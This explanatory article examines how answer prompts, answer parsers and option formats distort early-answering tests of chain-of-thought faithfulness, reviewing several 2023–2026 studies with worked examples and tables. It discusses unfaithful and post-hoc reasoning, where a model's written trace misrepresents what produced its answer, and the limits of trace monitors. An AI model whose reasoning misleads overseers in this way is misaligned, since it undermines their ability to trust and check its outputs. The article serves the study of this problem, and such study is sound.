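# How answer prompts and answer parsers distort tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness

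## How an early-answering test works and where a false answer change can enter

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer a question. People read traces to find out why a model gave an answer, and some AI safety proposals rely on monitors that scan traces for flawed logic or bad intentions.

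Both uses assume that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg, that faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) still quotes that definition and adds two common ways reasoning can be unfaithful. A trace can contain something that played no part in the real reasoning, or leave out something that caused the answer.

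Researchers can't check a trace against the process that produced the answer, because no independent record of that process exists. Although the trace comes before the answer, the model may have arrived at its answer at the outset and then written an argument to fit it. Researchers can, however, change the trace and see what happens to the answer. If the answer depends on the reasoning, removing or corrupting that reasoning should at least sometimes change the answer. The early-answering test, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023, cuts the trace short and asks for the answer at once.

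### The test in four steps

Take a small problem. Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 8 pens. How many pens does she have left? A model writes this trace:

1. Three boxes of 12 pens hold 36 pens.
2. Maya gives away 8, and 36 − 8 = 28.
3. Check: 28 + 8 = 36, which matches.
4. The answer is 28.

The experimenter first records the finished trace and its answer, 28. In reasoning models, the trace usually sits between an opening and a closing tag, and the final answer follows the closing tag. Sentence 4 is a terminal answer line, which means it states the answer outright. If an altered trace keeps such a line, the model can copy the answer from it.

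The experimenter then cuts or edits the trace. Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, down to an empty trace. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that choose to move up, down, left or right. It first removes the closing line that states the move, then makes cuts typically 20 tokens apart. Lanham and colleagues also replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest afresh. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, instead changes sentences in place by swapping operators and raising numbers by one. Editing in place leaves the later sentences unchanged, so the trace can contradict itself. If the experimenter changes only 36 to 37 in sentence 1, the trace begins with 37 pens but still ends with an answer of 28.

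A cut trace contains no final answer, so the experimenter adds an answer prompt, text such as "The answer is", to elicit one. An answer the model gives immediately after this prompt, without further reasoning, is a forced answer. Experimenters can instead use free continuation, where the model continues reasoning from the partial trace until it answers on its own. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) uses free continuation, restarting a model from intermediate points in its own trace and collecting the answers it reaches.

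Finally, an extractor, also known as a parser, turns the output into a recorded answer. It can be a rule, a program or a second model. The experimenter then compares the answers recorded before and after the intervention, and a difference between them is called an answer flip. This comparison needs a rule for what counts as the same answer, which is easy to write for 28 and 28.0 but not for free text. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares search queries by turning each into a vector and treating two queries as equal when their cosine similarity, a measure of closeness, is at least 0.9. A change of query that stays within that threshold does not count as a flip.

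The recorded answer depends on the question, the trace, the answer prompt and the extractor. A changed answer is evidence about the reasoning only if nothing but the trace changed, and often something else did. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) compares the answer at the end of an ordinary step-by-step reply with the answer to a new prompt that gives the question and asks for only a number. Lanham and colleagues put the same closing question after both the complete trace and the cut one, so the answer prompt stays the same. Cutting the trace still changes the form of the text as well as its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) controls for this confound with neutral filler of the same length.

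### Where the answer prompt goes

Experimenters put the answer prompt in one of three places. One is a new user turn. Lanham and colleagues ask, "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" and write the start of the model's reply, so the model only has to fill in its choice. The partial trace then becomes a finished reply, and the model answers a question about it.

Other experimenters add the text inside the reasoning, straight after the cut. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, append "Therefore, the final answer is" and `\boxed{`, the start of the LaTeX command that frames a result in mathematical writing. In the pen problem, if the cut came after sentence 1, the text would run from "hold 36 pens" directly into "Therefore, the final answer is", which suggests 36 when read as ordinary prose. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, append an instruction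 beginning "Stop reasoning now" to the partial trace at every step, and ask the model for a boxed answer based on its reasoning so far.

The third place is after the tag that closes the reasoning block. The experimenter inserts this tag and then starts the answer in a fixed format. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, follow the tag with `{"answer": "`, so that the next token should be an option letter. Datta and colleagues do the same for multiple-choice questions, open a box for numerical ones, and for tool use begin a tool call so that the next token is the tool's name. Although the format is familiar to the model, the situation is unfamiliar because the model did not end the reasoning itself. Boppana and colleagues call this prompting off-policy, meaning that the model is continuing from text it would not have produced itself. They chose their wording because it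 gave the highest rate of immediate one-letter answers. That is a sensible way to get an answer, but it does not show that the model would give the same letter under another wording.

### How the output becomes a recorded answer

An experimenter can read a model's answer from its token probabilities, without a written answer. Suppose the pen problem has four options, (A) 24, (B) 28, (C) 36 and (D) 44. Before a model emits its next token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the experimenter can look up the four letters and record the most likely one. Boppana and colleagues generate a single token, collect the scores of the option letters that appear among the 20 most likely tokens, and rescale them into a distribution over the options. This avoids parsing prose, but recording only the top letter can exaggerate small changes in probability and hide large ones. If the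 probability of (B) falls from 51 to 49 per cent, the answer may be counted as changed, while a fall from 95 to 55 per cent is not counted.

The second common readout is a short generated string. Wang and Zhu have the model always pick the most likely token and stop at the first closing brace or after 64 tokens. Parekh and Goyal also set a 64-token limit. For programming problems, they run the forced code against test cases, so the test suite acts as the answer extractor.

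The extractor has to do the most when the model writes a full reply. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* looks for a boxed expression, then "the answer is", then an equals sign near the end of a line, and if all of these fail, it takes the last number in the reply. Garcia's extractor prefers a line that opens with a clean integer, and evaluates simple arithmetic where necessary. If a model replied "36 − 8", such a rule could record 28, and the extractor rather than the model would have done the last step of the problem. A judge model can handle looser language. The judge in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) maps an answer given in words to the matching option letter.

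Full replies bring two further complications. The model may keep reasoning before it answers, even when told to answer directly, which is why *Thinking Inertia* (2026) separates the visible text before an answer from the answer itself. The answer is then no longer forced. The reply may also contain no answer, for instance because a token limit cut it off during the reasoning, as in a first run that *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes. Researchers then have to decide whether to count the unparsed output as a flip, count it as a match or exclude it.

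### Real, false and hidden flips

Suppose the experimenter changes sentence 1 of the pen trace to "Three boxes of 12 pens hold 37 pens" and has the model rewrite the rest. The model subtracts 8 and answers 29. Other wordings of the answer prompt also produce 29, and anyone who reads the output sees 29. This is a real flip because the altered reasoning changed the answer.

The experimenter now restores the original trace, cuts it after sentence 1 and adds "Therefore, the final answer is" with an opened box. The model writes 36, so the experimenter records a flip from 28 to 36. But suppose the model immediately answers 28 when the same cut trace is followed by a question in a new user turn. Then the model could do without sentences 2 to 4, and the wording of the first prompt led it to give an intermediate value. This is a false flip, meaning a recorded flip caused by the answer prompt, the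 extractor or sampling noise rather than by the change to the reasoning.

Wang and Zhu give an example of this. A problem defines f(x) = 2^x and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The correct answer is 256. When the model was forced to answer a tenth of the way through its trace, it gave 4, the value after two of the four applications of f. Wang and Zhu compare the model to a student who has to hand in an answer mid-calculation and writes down whatever is on the scratch pad.

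They blame the prompt because free continuations from the same point reached 256. That evidence is weaker than it looks because a free continuation can write out the missing steps. In the pen trace, a free continuation from sentence 1 would also reach 28, but it could write the subtraction out again, so it cannot show that the model had 28 available without the subtraction. If every short prompt yields 36, the better reading is that the model still needed sentence 2 and the flip is real. To isolate the prompt's effect, the experimenter has to hold the partial trace fixed and vary only the added text. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this kind of design, comparing continuations of the same partial reasoning with and without a short cue.

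The extractor alone can produce a false answer change. If the trace is cut after sentence 2, the model may correctly reply, "She has 28 of the 36 pens left." This reply contains no box, no "the answer is" and no equals sign, so a cascade that falls back on the last number records 36. Punctuation can also cause a false change. An early version of Wang and Zhu's extractor removed a closing brace from the end of the output and then a full stop. Given "28}.", it found no brace at the end, removed the full stop, and left "28}", which does not match 28.

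Sampling noise can change the answer even when the prompt and the extractor both work correctly. When a model picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can yield 28 on one run and 26 on the next, so comparing a single run before the cut with a single run after it cannot show whether the cut changed the answer. Always picking the most likely token removes the randomness from the forced answer, but the answer remains sensitive to the prompt's wording.

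A hidden flip is the opposite error, a real change of answer that the answer prompt or the extractor conceals. In the edited trace, the model's answer moved from 28 to 29. Some models' vocabularies split numbers into single digits, so a readout that records only the next token would record "2" both times. Datta and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping only numerical questions whose correct answer is a single token. A wrong answer along the way can still be longer, though. If the correct answer is 2, this readout can't distinguish a forced answer of 2 from one of 28. The list of options can also hide a flip. It offers 24, 28, 36 and 44, so a model whose reasoning now leads to 29 can't select that answer and may well choose 28.

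### What researchers argue from the flip rate

The flip rate is the share of traces in which the recorded answer changed. Researchers read a low rate as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which is written after the conclusion is already fixed. On this reading, if the model answers 28 after every cut, even the one that removes all four sentences, those sentences explain the decision but did not produce it. Datta and colleagues call such text post-decision explanation. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when forced answers or the model's internal activations reveal the final choice well before a reader of the trace could infer it. A high flip rate supports the view that the answer depends on the reasoning.

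Neither inference establishes whether the reasoning is faithful. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can still be unfaithful. Parekh and Goyal separate three questions: whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable (temporal faithfulness), whether the written premises entail the answer (logical), and whether the visible steps caused the internal computation (causal). The check in sentence 3 of the pen trace comes after the model has already written 28, so it fails the temporal standard even though its logic is good.

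Within those limits, the verdict still depends on the rate, so an error in the rate carries over. False flips make a model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. They can also distort the apparent timing of a decision. An early cut often leaves only intermediate values in the text, and a prompt that draws them out will make the answer seem to settle later than it did. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* makes the link between flips and faithfulness explicit, because its algorithm scores a case as faithful exactly when the two recorded answers differ. Under that rule, a correct reply of "28 of the 36 pens", misread as 36, would count as faithful. Hidden flips make a model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is. A model that carried the planted 37 through to 29 has clearly used its reasoning, but if only the first digit of its answer were recorded, it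 would count as having ignored it.

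## The 2023 early-answering test and its forced choice

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, first ran the early-answering test on a single model, a dialogue assistant with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Three cover school science (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA). The others contain algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from China's civil service examination (LogiQA), exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and short texts to complete (HellaSwag).

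"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" sampled 100 traces for every question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. After each cut, the researchers added a closing question asking for the "single, most likely answer" and read off the probability of each option letter as the next token. They then counted how often a cut trace led to the same answer as the complete one.

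### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues plot the share of matching answers against the share of the trace that the model received. The curve ends at 100 per cent because the answer from the complete trace is compared with itself. They summarise the curve by the area over the curve (AOC), the area between it and a horizontal line at 100 per cent. A large AOC means that the answer kept changing until late in the trace, which they interpret as less post-hoc reasoning.

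Suppose a batch of four-sentence traces gives match rates of 40 per cent with no sentences, 50 with one, 70 with two, 90 with three and 100 with all four. The shortfalls from 100 per cent are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Straight lines between the points make four strips, each 0.25 wide, and the area of a strip is its width times the average of the shortfalls at its two edges:

AOC = 0.25 × (0.55 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.30

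Lanham and colleagues calculate an area for each trace length and average the areas, weighting each length by its share of the samples. If half the traces had four sentences, with an area of 0.30 for that length, and half had five, with an area of 0.20, the task would score 0.25.

Curves with different shapes can produce the same score. A model that matches about 66 per cent of the time after every cut, and reaches 100 per cent only when the fourth sentence is restored, also scores 0.30. The entire increase then comes from that last sentence, which in these traces often states the answer outright. Garcia's *The Last Word Often Wins* discusses this complication.

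The eight tasks gave very different areas:

| Task | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

Much of this range follows from how well the model does without reasoning. On ARC Easy, it is right 96 per cent of the time with or without reasoning. Even if its errors never fell on the same question, it would be right both times on 92 per cent of questions, so reasoning could change at most 8 per cent of its answers. The AQuA accuracies set no such limit, and reasoning changed the answer there more than 60 per cent of the time.

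LogiQA is harder to explain because it has the second-largest area, yet reasoning raises accuracy by only one percentage point. Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning may be faithful even where it doesn't improve performance. They may be right, but the model gets most of these questions wrong with or without reasoning, so when its answer changes, it may sometimes just be switching from one guess to another.

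The 2023 paper describes each of its interventions as "not meant to be conclusive evidence" of faithfulness, since each can rule out only one way for reasoning to be unfaithful. Its summary for a general audience, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, is just as careful about the opposite result, calling an early match "a possible sign of unfaithful reasoning". A critical essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains why it is only a possible sign. If a question is very easy for a model, the trace and the answer can both accurately report something the model already knew, so removing the trace doesn't change the answer even though nothing in the trace was false.

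### What an option letter can hide

A readout limited to option letters always gives a parsable answer. Lanham and colleagues also tested smaller models on addition problems, where the model had to write an integer between two tags. The two smallest models, with 810 million and 1.6 billion parameters, didn't do so consistently, and the researchers left them out of the addition results. On multiple-choice questions, the same two models always gave a letter.

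The drawback is that a letter comes back whether or not the model has an answer. Take the pen problem again, with the options (A) 24, (B) 28, (C) 36 and (D) 44, and remove the whole trace. Imagine a model that has no idea and puts 27 per cent on B, slightly more than on the other letters. Another model favours the letter B whatever the question is, and a third has worked out that 28 pens remain. If the researchers record only the top letter, all three get a B. The full probabilities would expose the guess, but they can't separate the letter preference from the worked-out answer, because both may put 95 per cent on B. Reordering the options can. If 28 moves to position D, the model that worked it out will follow it there, while the model with a letter preference stays at B. (A further difficulty is that the most probable letter may not be the answer the model would have written out.)

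A random guess can also match the final answer by chance, with a probability of one quarter on a four-option question and one half on a yes-or-no question. These chance matches limit the area over the curve more on tasks with fewer options, so scores from tasks with different numbers of options are not strictly comparable.

The list of options can also hide a flip, as with the answer of 29 in the pen problem. In their test with planted mistakes, Lanham and colleagues noticed that when the model's result was not on the list, it often chose the closest option. In their example, 30 per cent of a fictional population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2 per cent of the population. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent.

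The example doesn't quite fit the remark, because 7.2 is closer to 6 than 4.67 is. If the model had taken the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have recorded no change even though the planted mistake had carried through the whole calculation.

### The same metric on decomposed questions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), released at the same time by an overlapping team, used the test to compare ways of eliciting reasoning. In one of these, factored decomposition, a model splits each question into subquestions, answers each in a separate context, and then answers the original question from the collected subanswers. The paper reports the area over the curve on a scale of 0 to 100, calculated with the same straight-line strips as above and averaged over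 four tasks. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 10.8 with 86.0 per cent accuracy, and factored decomposition scored 20.5 with 81.8 per cent accuracy.

They interpret the higher score as greater faithfulness, but the answer prompt changed along with the reasoning. In the ordinary condition, the reasoning is part of the model's own reply, and a new user turn asks for the most likely answer. Under factored decomposition, the subanswers appear below the question in the user's turn, and the model answers directly. A model might well rely more on text that a user supplied.

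An intermediate method, in which the model writes subquestions and subanswers in a single reply laid out like ordinary reasoning, helps to separate the two explanations. Its truncation score was 11.7, barely above the 10.8 for ordinary reasoning. When the researchers planted mistakes, its answers changed 28.7 per cent of the time, against 9.6 per cent for ordinary reasoning. With the layout held constant, decomposition made the model much more sensitive to mistakes but hardly more sensitive to cuts. The truncation score doubled only where the layout changed too, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of that increase the layout explains.

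### Letter preference in weak models

Lanham and colleagues also asked whether larger models rely less on their reasoning. To save computation, they dropped the intermediate cuts and compared only the answers given with the full trace and with no trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six, it also changed its answer more often than smaller models did. The share of unchanged answers therefore falls and then rises as model size increases. Lanham and colleagues concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task.

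Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tried to reproduce the V with three families of openly available models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). They used the same eight tasks and sampling settings. They also restricted the answer to option letters, but used a different prompt, "So the right answer is (". The Pythia models also produced a V when both answers came from the same ordering of the options.

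On the left arm of that V, the smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.4 per cent of ARC Easy questions, which by the 2023 metric makes its reasoning almost entirely post-hoc. But the model was picking the same letter nearly every time, and it got only about a quarter of those questions right, no better than chance. The same habit shows up clearly on TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the original dataset is always A. Without any reasoning, the model scored 100 per cent on the original ordering and 26 per cent after the options were shuffled.

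In the first version of their paper, Bentham and colleagues dealt with this by showing the options in different orders for the answers with and without reasoning. The same letter then refers to different content, so choosing it twice no longer counts as giving the same answer. The smallest Pythia model's match rate on ARC Easy dropped from 99.4 to 25.0 per cent. The rate for the largest Llama 2 model, which gets over 90 per cent of these questions right, fell only from 91.1 to 89.2 per cent.

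Shuffling has a flaw of its own. It changes the order of the options at the same time as it adds the reasoning, so an answer that moves could have moved for either reason. In the final version, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published with a Reproducibility Certification, Bentham and colleagues put the shuffled comparison in an appendix and corrected the original metric instead. Their correction uses two rates:

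U = the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter with and without reasoning

N = the share of questions on which the model, without reasoning both times, picks the same letter before and after a shuffle of the options

Normalised unfaithfulness = U / N

The normalised score is U divided by N, where U is the 2023 metric and N is how often the model picks the same letter when only the order of the options changes. A model that answers D to every four-option question has a U and an N of 100 per cent, so it scores 1. A model that guesses uniformly at random has 25 per cent for both, and also scores 1. A model that always knows the right answer has a U of 100 per cent, but its N is only 25 per cent because a random shuffle leaves the right option in the same position a quarter of the time, so it scores 4. The first and last of these models therefore have the same uncorrected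 score but very different normalised scores.

With this correction, the V disappeared. Bentham and colleagues interpret this to mean that the small models had looked unfaithful because they preferred certain answer positions. However, the correction estimates this preference only from answers given without reasoning, so it would miss a preference that appears only after a reasoning trace.

After the correction, normalised unfaithfulness was strongly related to accuracy. A linear fit on accuracy explained about three quarters of the variation in the metric (R² = 0.74). In the first version, R² was 0.91 for the shuffled comparison but only 0.06 with the options in the same order, because letter preference had been masking the relationship.

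Some of it follows from accuracy alone, as on ARC Easy, because a model that is right both times must give the same answer both times. The always-right model in the example above gets the highest possible unfaithfulness score without anyone examining its reasoning. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may store in their parameters the information that the steps would otherwise spell out. They advise against using the rate of answer changes to assess faithfulness. That advice seems right for comparing models of different accuracy, since a difference in the rate could simply mean that the questions are easier for one model.

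### How much of the 2023 result survives

Bentham and colleagues could not run their checks on Anthropic's models. They had access to only one size of Claude at a time, and the protocol needs more control over the model's output than the public interface gave. They acknowledge that the small models of 2023 may not have shared the letter preference. Lanham and colleagues don't report how they ordered the options, so this remains uncertain.

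The left arm of the V is the most doubtful part. Lanham and colleagues suspected that models below 13 billion parameters couldn't yet make use of reasoning, and those models did gain little or no accuracy from it. But a model that always picked the same letter would produce the same results. The right arm is better supported, because Llama 2 shows a similar rise in unchanged answers even when the options are shuffled between conditions. On ARC Easy, the rate rises from 67 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 75 at 13 billion and 89 at 70 billion. But on AQuA, where Llama 2 is weak, it stays between 23 and 27 per cent at all three sizes, close to what guessing would give.

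The ranking of tasks comes from the 175-billion-parameter model alone. Letter preference can't explain the low end of the ranking, because a model that merely favoured a letter would not get 96 per cent of ARC Easy right without reasoning. On AQuA the model was right only 28 per cent of the time without reasoning, so a letter preference could have affected its answers there. If it did, and if it persisted after the trace, it would have added matches and made the area smaller, so the figure of 0.44 would be too low.

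### Later tests of size and reliance

The 2023 tasks can't show whether larger models rely less on what they write or can simply answer more of the questions without writing anything. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) separates these explanations with a task that models can't do without writing out the steps. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model has to track them through up to 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaces one written arrangement with a wrong but valid one and lets the model continue. Because there are 24 possible final arrangements, a match by chance is rare.

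Xin tested 25 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. Without written steps, every model that could do the task at all was at chance on problems with four or more swaps. With written steps, the share of runs in which the continuation and the answer followed the planted error rose from 16–18 per cent in the smallest Qwen3 models to 97–100 per cent in the largest. This is the reverse of the 2023 trend. Xin's explanation is that a larger model can disregard its reasoning when it can solve the problem internally, and uses its reasoning more consistently when it cannot.

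Reliance and step accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 across the 25 models. Xin presents this as confirmation of what Bentham and colleagues found, but the two correlations are in opposite directions. More accurate models seemed to depend less on their reasoning on the multiple-choice tasks, whereas they depended on it more on the box task. A change in reliance with model size is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows whether the models could have answered without the trace.

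Xin's models write out their answers, so some outputs again cannot be parsed. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model followed the planted error in about 63 per cent of the runs with a readable answer. Its rate across all runs was only 29 per cent, which looks like weak reliance, because 54 per cent of runs contained no readable answer. Forcing the model to choose a letter would have produced an answer in every one of those unreadable runs.

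Forced choices still cause problems with small models. When Boppana and colleagues compared sizes of DeepSeek-R1, a family of open-weight reasoning models, they left out GPQA-D, a set of difficult science questions, because the smaller models' answer choices collapsed and confounded the early readout. On the easier MMLU questions, they compared forced answers with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activations. Forced answers lagged behind the probes in smaller models but caught up as model size increased. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar answer prompt caused the lag. If so, forced answers miss some of the answers that small models have already settled on, and the prompt causes part of any trend with size.

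*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that larger models depend less on the final part of the trace, and suggests either memorised answers or stronger internal reasoning as the cause. Cutting off that part did less damage than inserting a wrong value. The 2023 results showed the same pattern, with a larger area for planted mistakes than for cuts on all eight tasks.

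*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reuses the area over the curve but records accuracy after each fifth of the trace, whereas Lanham and colleagues recorded agreement with the model's own final answer. The two measures can give opposite results. If a model gives the same wrong answer after every cut, its area is 0 by the 2023 definition. When the area is measured between accuracy and a line at 100 per cent, the same model scores 1, as would a model that depends entirely on its reasoning.

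*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides human judgements for checking tests such as early answering. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They saw only the text, so their labels do not record what happened inside the model. They also looked for more than early answering can detect, which is whether the answer depends on the reasoning. About 58 per cent of the traces they called unfaithful had gaps or contradictions in the argument, but a model's answer can depend completely on a flawed argument.

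## Five wordings of the answer prompt on the same partial reasoning

Lanham et al. and Bentham et al. each used one answer prompt, so their results can't show how much its wording mattered. Wang and Zhu tried five wordings on the same partial traces. They also let the models continue reasoning from the same cutoff points to see which answers the models would reach on their own.

Wang and Zhu wanted to help developers save money by stopping a trace once the model has its answer. But on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, stopping at the first forced answer lowered the accuracy of four Qwen3 configurations by 41 to 62 percentage points. When the model instead continued freely from a very early cut, it usually reached the right answer. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model already has the answer at that point and that the answer prompt fails to bring it out. They call this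 the detection–extraction gap.

Free continuation may instead have given the model time to work out the answer, as in the earlier pen problem. If so, the rest of the trace produced the answer, and a changed answer is a real flip rather than a false one, as Wang and Zhu interpret it.

### Forced answers and free continuations

Wang and Zhu tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (32 and 8 billion parameters), each with its thinking mode on and off, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3 wrote about 2,880 tokens per MATH-500 problem with thinking on and about 700 with it off. The tests also covered 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and 164 programming tasks (HumanEval). The researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length, from 10 to 90 per cent.

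Wang and Zhu forced an answer with the boxed prompt quoted earlier, using greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and a limit of 64 tokens. For free continuation, they added no text and sampled eight continuations from the same cut. The score is the share of the eight that end in the correct answer, so if six continuations of the pen problem reached 28, it would score 0.75. They count a problem as recoverable if it scores at least 0.75 for GPT-OSS and the thinking models, or at least 0.875 for the non-thinking models.

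Eight samples give only a rough score for a single problem. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, puts the chance that the score is off by more than 0.25 at no more than 2 × exp(−2 × 8 × 0.25²), or about 0.74. It therefore guarantees only a 26 per cent probability that the score lies within 0.25 of its true value, while Wang and Zhu cite it for a probability of at least 91 per cent. Averages over hundreds of problems are far more reliable.

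The two procedures differ in more than the answer prompt. One decodes greedily and the other samples. They also generate different amounts of further text. A forced answer has at most 64 tokens, while the continuations Wang and Zhu measured from the 10 per cent cut for the 32-billion-parameter thinking model averaged 2,276, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original traces.

### The wording comparison

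To test whether their prompt was to blame, Wang and Zhu repeated the forced answers with four other wordings on 100 MATH-500 problems, all at the 10 per cent cut. They print only the original wording in full and identify the others by short labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after they fixed a string-stripping bug in their extractor.

| Wording | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | GPT-OSS-120B |
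|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Therefore, the final answer is", opened box) | 35 | 27 | 26 |
| Natural (box-like) | 41 | 28 | 23 |
| Soft ("answer is") | 35 | 29 | 18 |
| Direct ("Final answer:") | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Plain (bare number) | 5 | 22 | 0 |
| Free continuation | 80 | 78 | 94 |

Within each column, the five forced results come from the same model, problems and cuts, and only the added text varies. Given a tenth of the trace, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 5 problems out of 100 correctly with the plain wording and 41 with the natural wording. The spread was smaller for the other two models, at 13 and 26 percentage points.

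The natural wording did best on the larger Qwen3 model, the soft wording on the smaller one, and the original wording on GPT-OSS. With 100 problems, each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the small differences among these three wordings mean little. The direct and plain wordings did worse than the others on all three models.

Some of that deficit may come from the extractor. Without an opened box, the output has no closing brace to mark the end of the answer, and a model can keep writing until it reaches the token limit. GPT-OSS scored 0 out of 100 with the plain wording, although it solves 96 per cent of MATH-500 when it finishes its traces. A score that low is a good reason to read the raw outputs. Wang and Zhu looked for pure formatting errors and found none, but they checked only failures under the original wording.

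Free continuation beat every wording on every model by at least 39 points, so one badly chosen phrase did not create the whole gap. Wang and Zhu take this as ruling out sensitivity to format, but the size of the gap does depend on the phrase. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it ranges from 39 to 75 points.

They also ranked the wordings by how far each is from text the model would naturally produce, and predicted that the less natural wordings would have larger gaps. Averaged over the three models, the gaps are 53 points for the natural wording, 55 for the original, 57 for the soft, 69 for the direct and 75 for the plain. This matches the predicted order exactly, giving a Spearman rank correlation of 1.0. However, the correlation is based on only five wordings, and Wang and Zhu ranked them by judgement, without measuring how unnatural each one is. The order also differs on the 8-billion-parameter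 model alone, where the soft wording has the smallest gap and the direct wording the largest, and the correlation drops to 0.6.

### What the models wrote instead

In the full run on MATH-500, Wang and Zhu found 208 problems that the 32-billion-parameter thinking model solved by free continuation from the 10 per cent cut but got wrong when forced to answer. They sorted the wrong answers into three types. In 59 per cent, the output was at most two characters long, which they describe as a premature stop. Another 30 per cent were recognisable intermediate results, such as an expression not yet simplified. The remaining 11 per cent had the wrong sign or parity, or were off by one.

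All eight free continuations reached the correct answer in both printed examples. One is the problem with f(x) = 2^x, where the model gave 4 instead of 256. The other asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The terms form fifty pairs that each equal −1, so the answer is −50, but the forced answer was 50 until 80 per cent of the way through the trace.

Wang and Zhu present the answers 4 and 50 as an intermediate value and a sign error. But both are at most two characters long, so a rule based on length alone would have counted them as premature stops. Premature stops, the largest category, may therefore include many errors of the other two types. We can't tell from it how often the prompt produced a random short string and how often it produced a number the model had just calculated.

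### How the gap closes, and which gap it is

Forced answers improve as the model receives more of its trace. Wang and Zhu give these gaps for MATH-500, in percentage points:

| Model | 10% of trace | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 54 | 44 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 51 | 40 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | 41 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 | 55 | 38 | 12 | 6 |

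A finer set of cuts, on 50 problems with the 32-billion-parameter thinking model, shows which side moves. Free continuation scored about 90 per cent at the 2 per cent cut and 88 per cent halfway through the trace. Forced accuracy climbed from 32 to 91 per cent over the same stretch, so by the midpoint it was slightly ahead. (All the forced accuracies in this test are multiples of 1/34, which suggests that they come from only 34 of the 50 problems.)

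Wang and Zhu use the word "gap" for more than one quantity. For the 32-billion-parameter thinking model at the 10 per cent cut, they report all of the following:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 36 points | The share of problems counted as recoverable (70%) minus forced accuracy (34%) |
| 54 points | The mean share of correct continuations minus forced accuracy |
| 45 points | The free-continuation score (80%) minus forced accuracy (35%) on the 100 problems of the wording comparison |
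| 42 per cent | The 208 problems solved freely but not when forced, apparently as a share of all 500 |

The paper's method section defines the gap using the share of recoverable problems, which gives 36 points. The table of gaps by trace position uses the mean share instead. A gap of 54 points implies a mean share of 88 per cent, but elsewhere the paper gives 75 and 82 per cent for the same model and cut. Since 88 per cent is close to the paper's figure for solvable problems alone, the 54 points may leave out problems that the model never solved.

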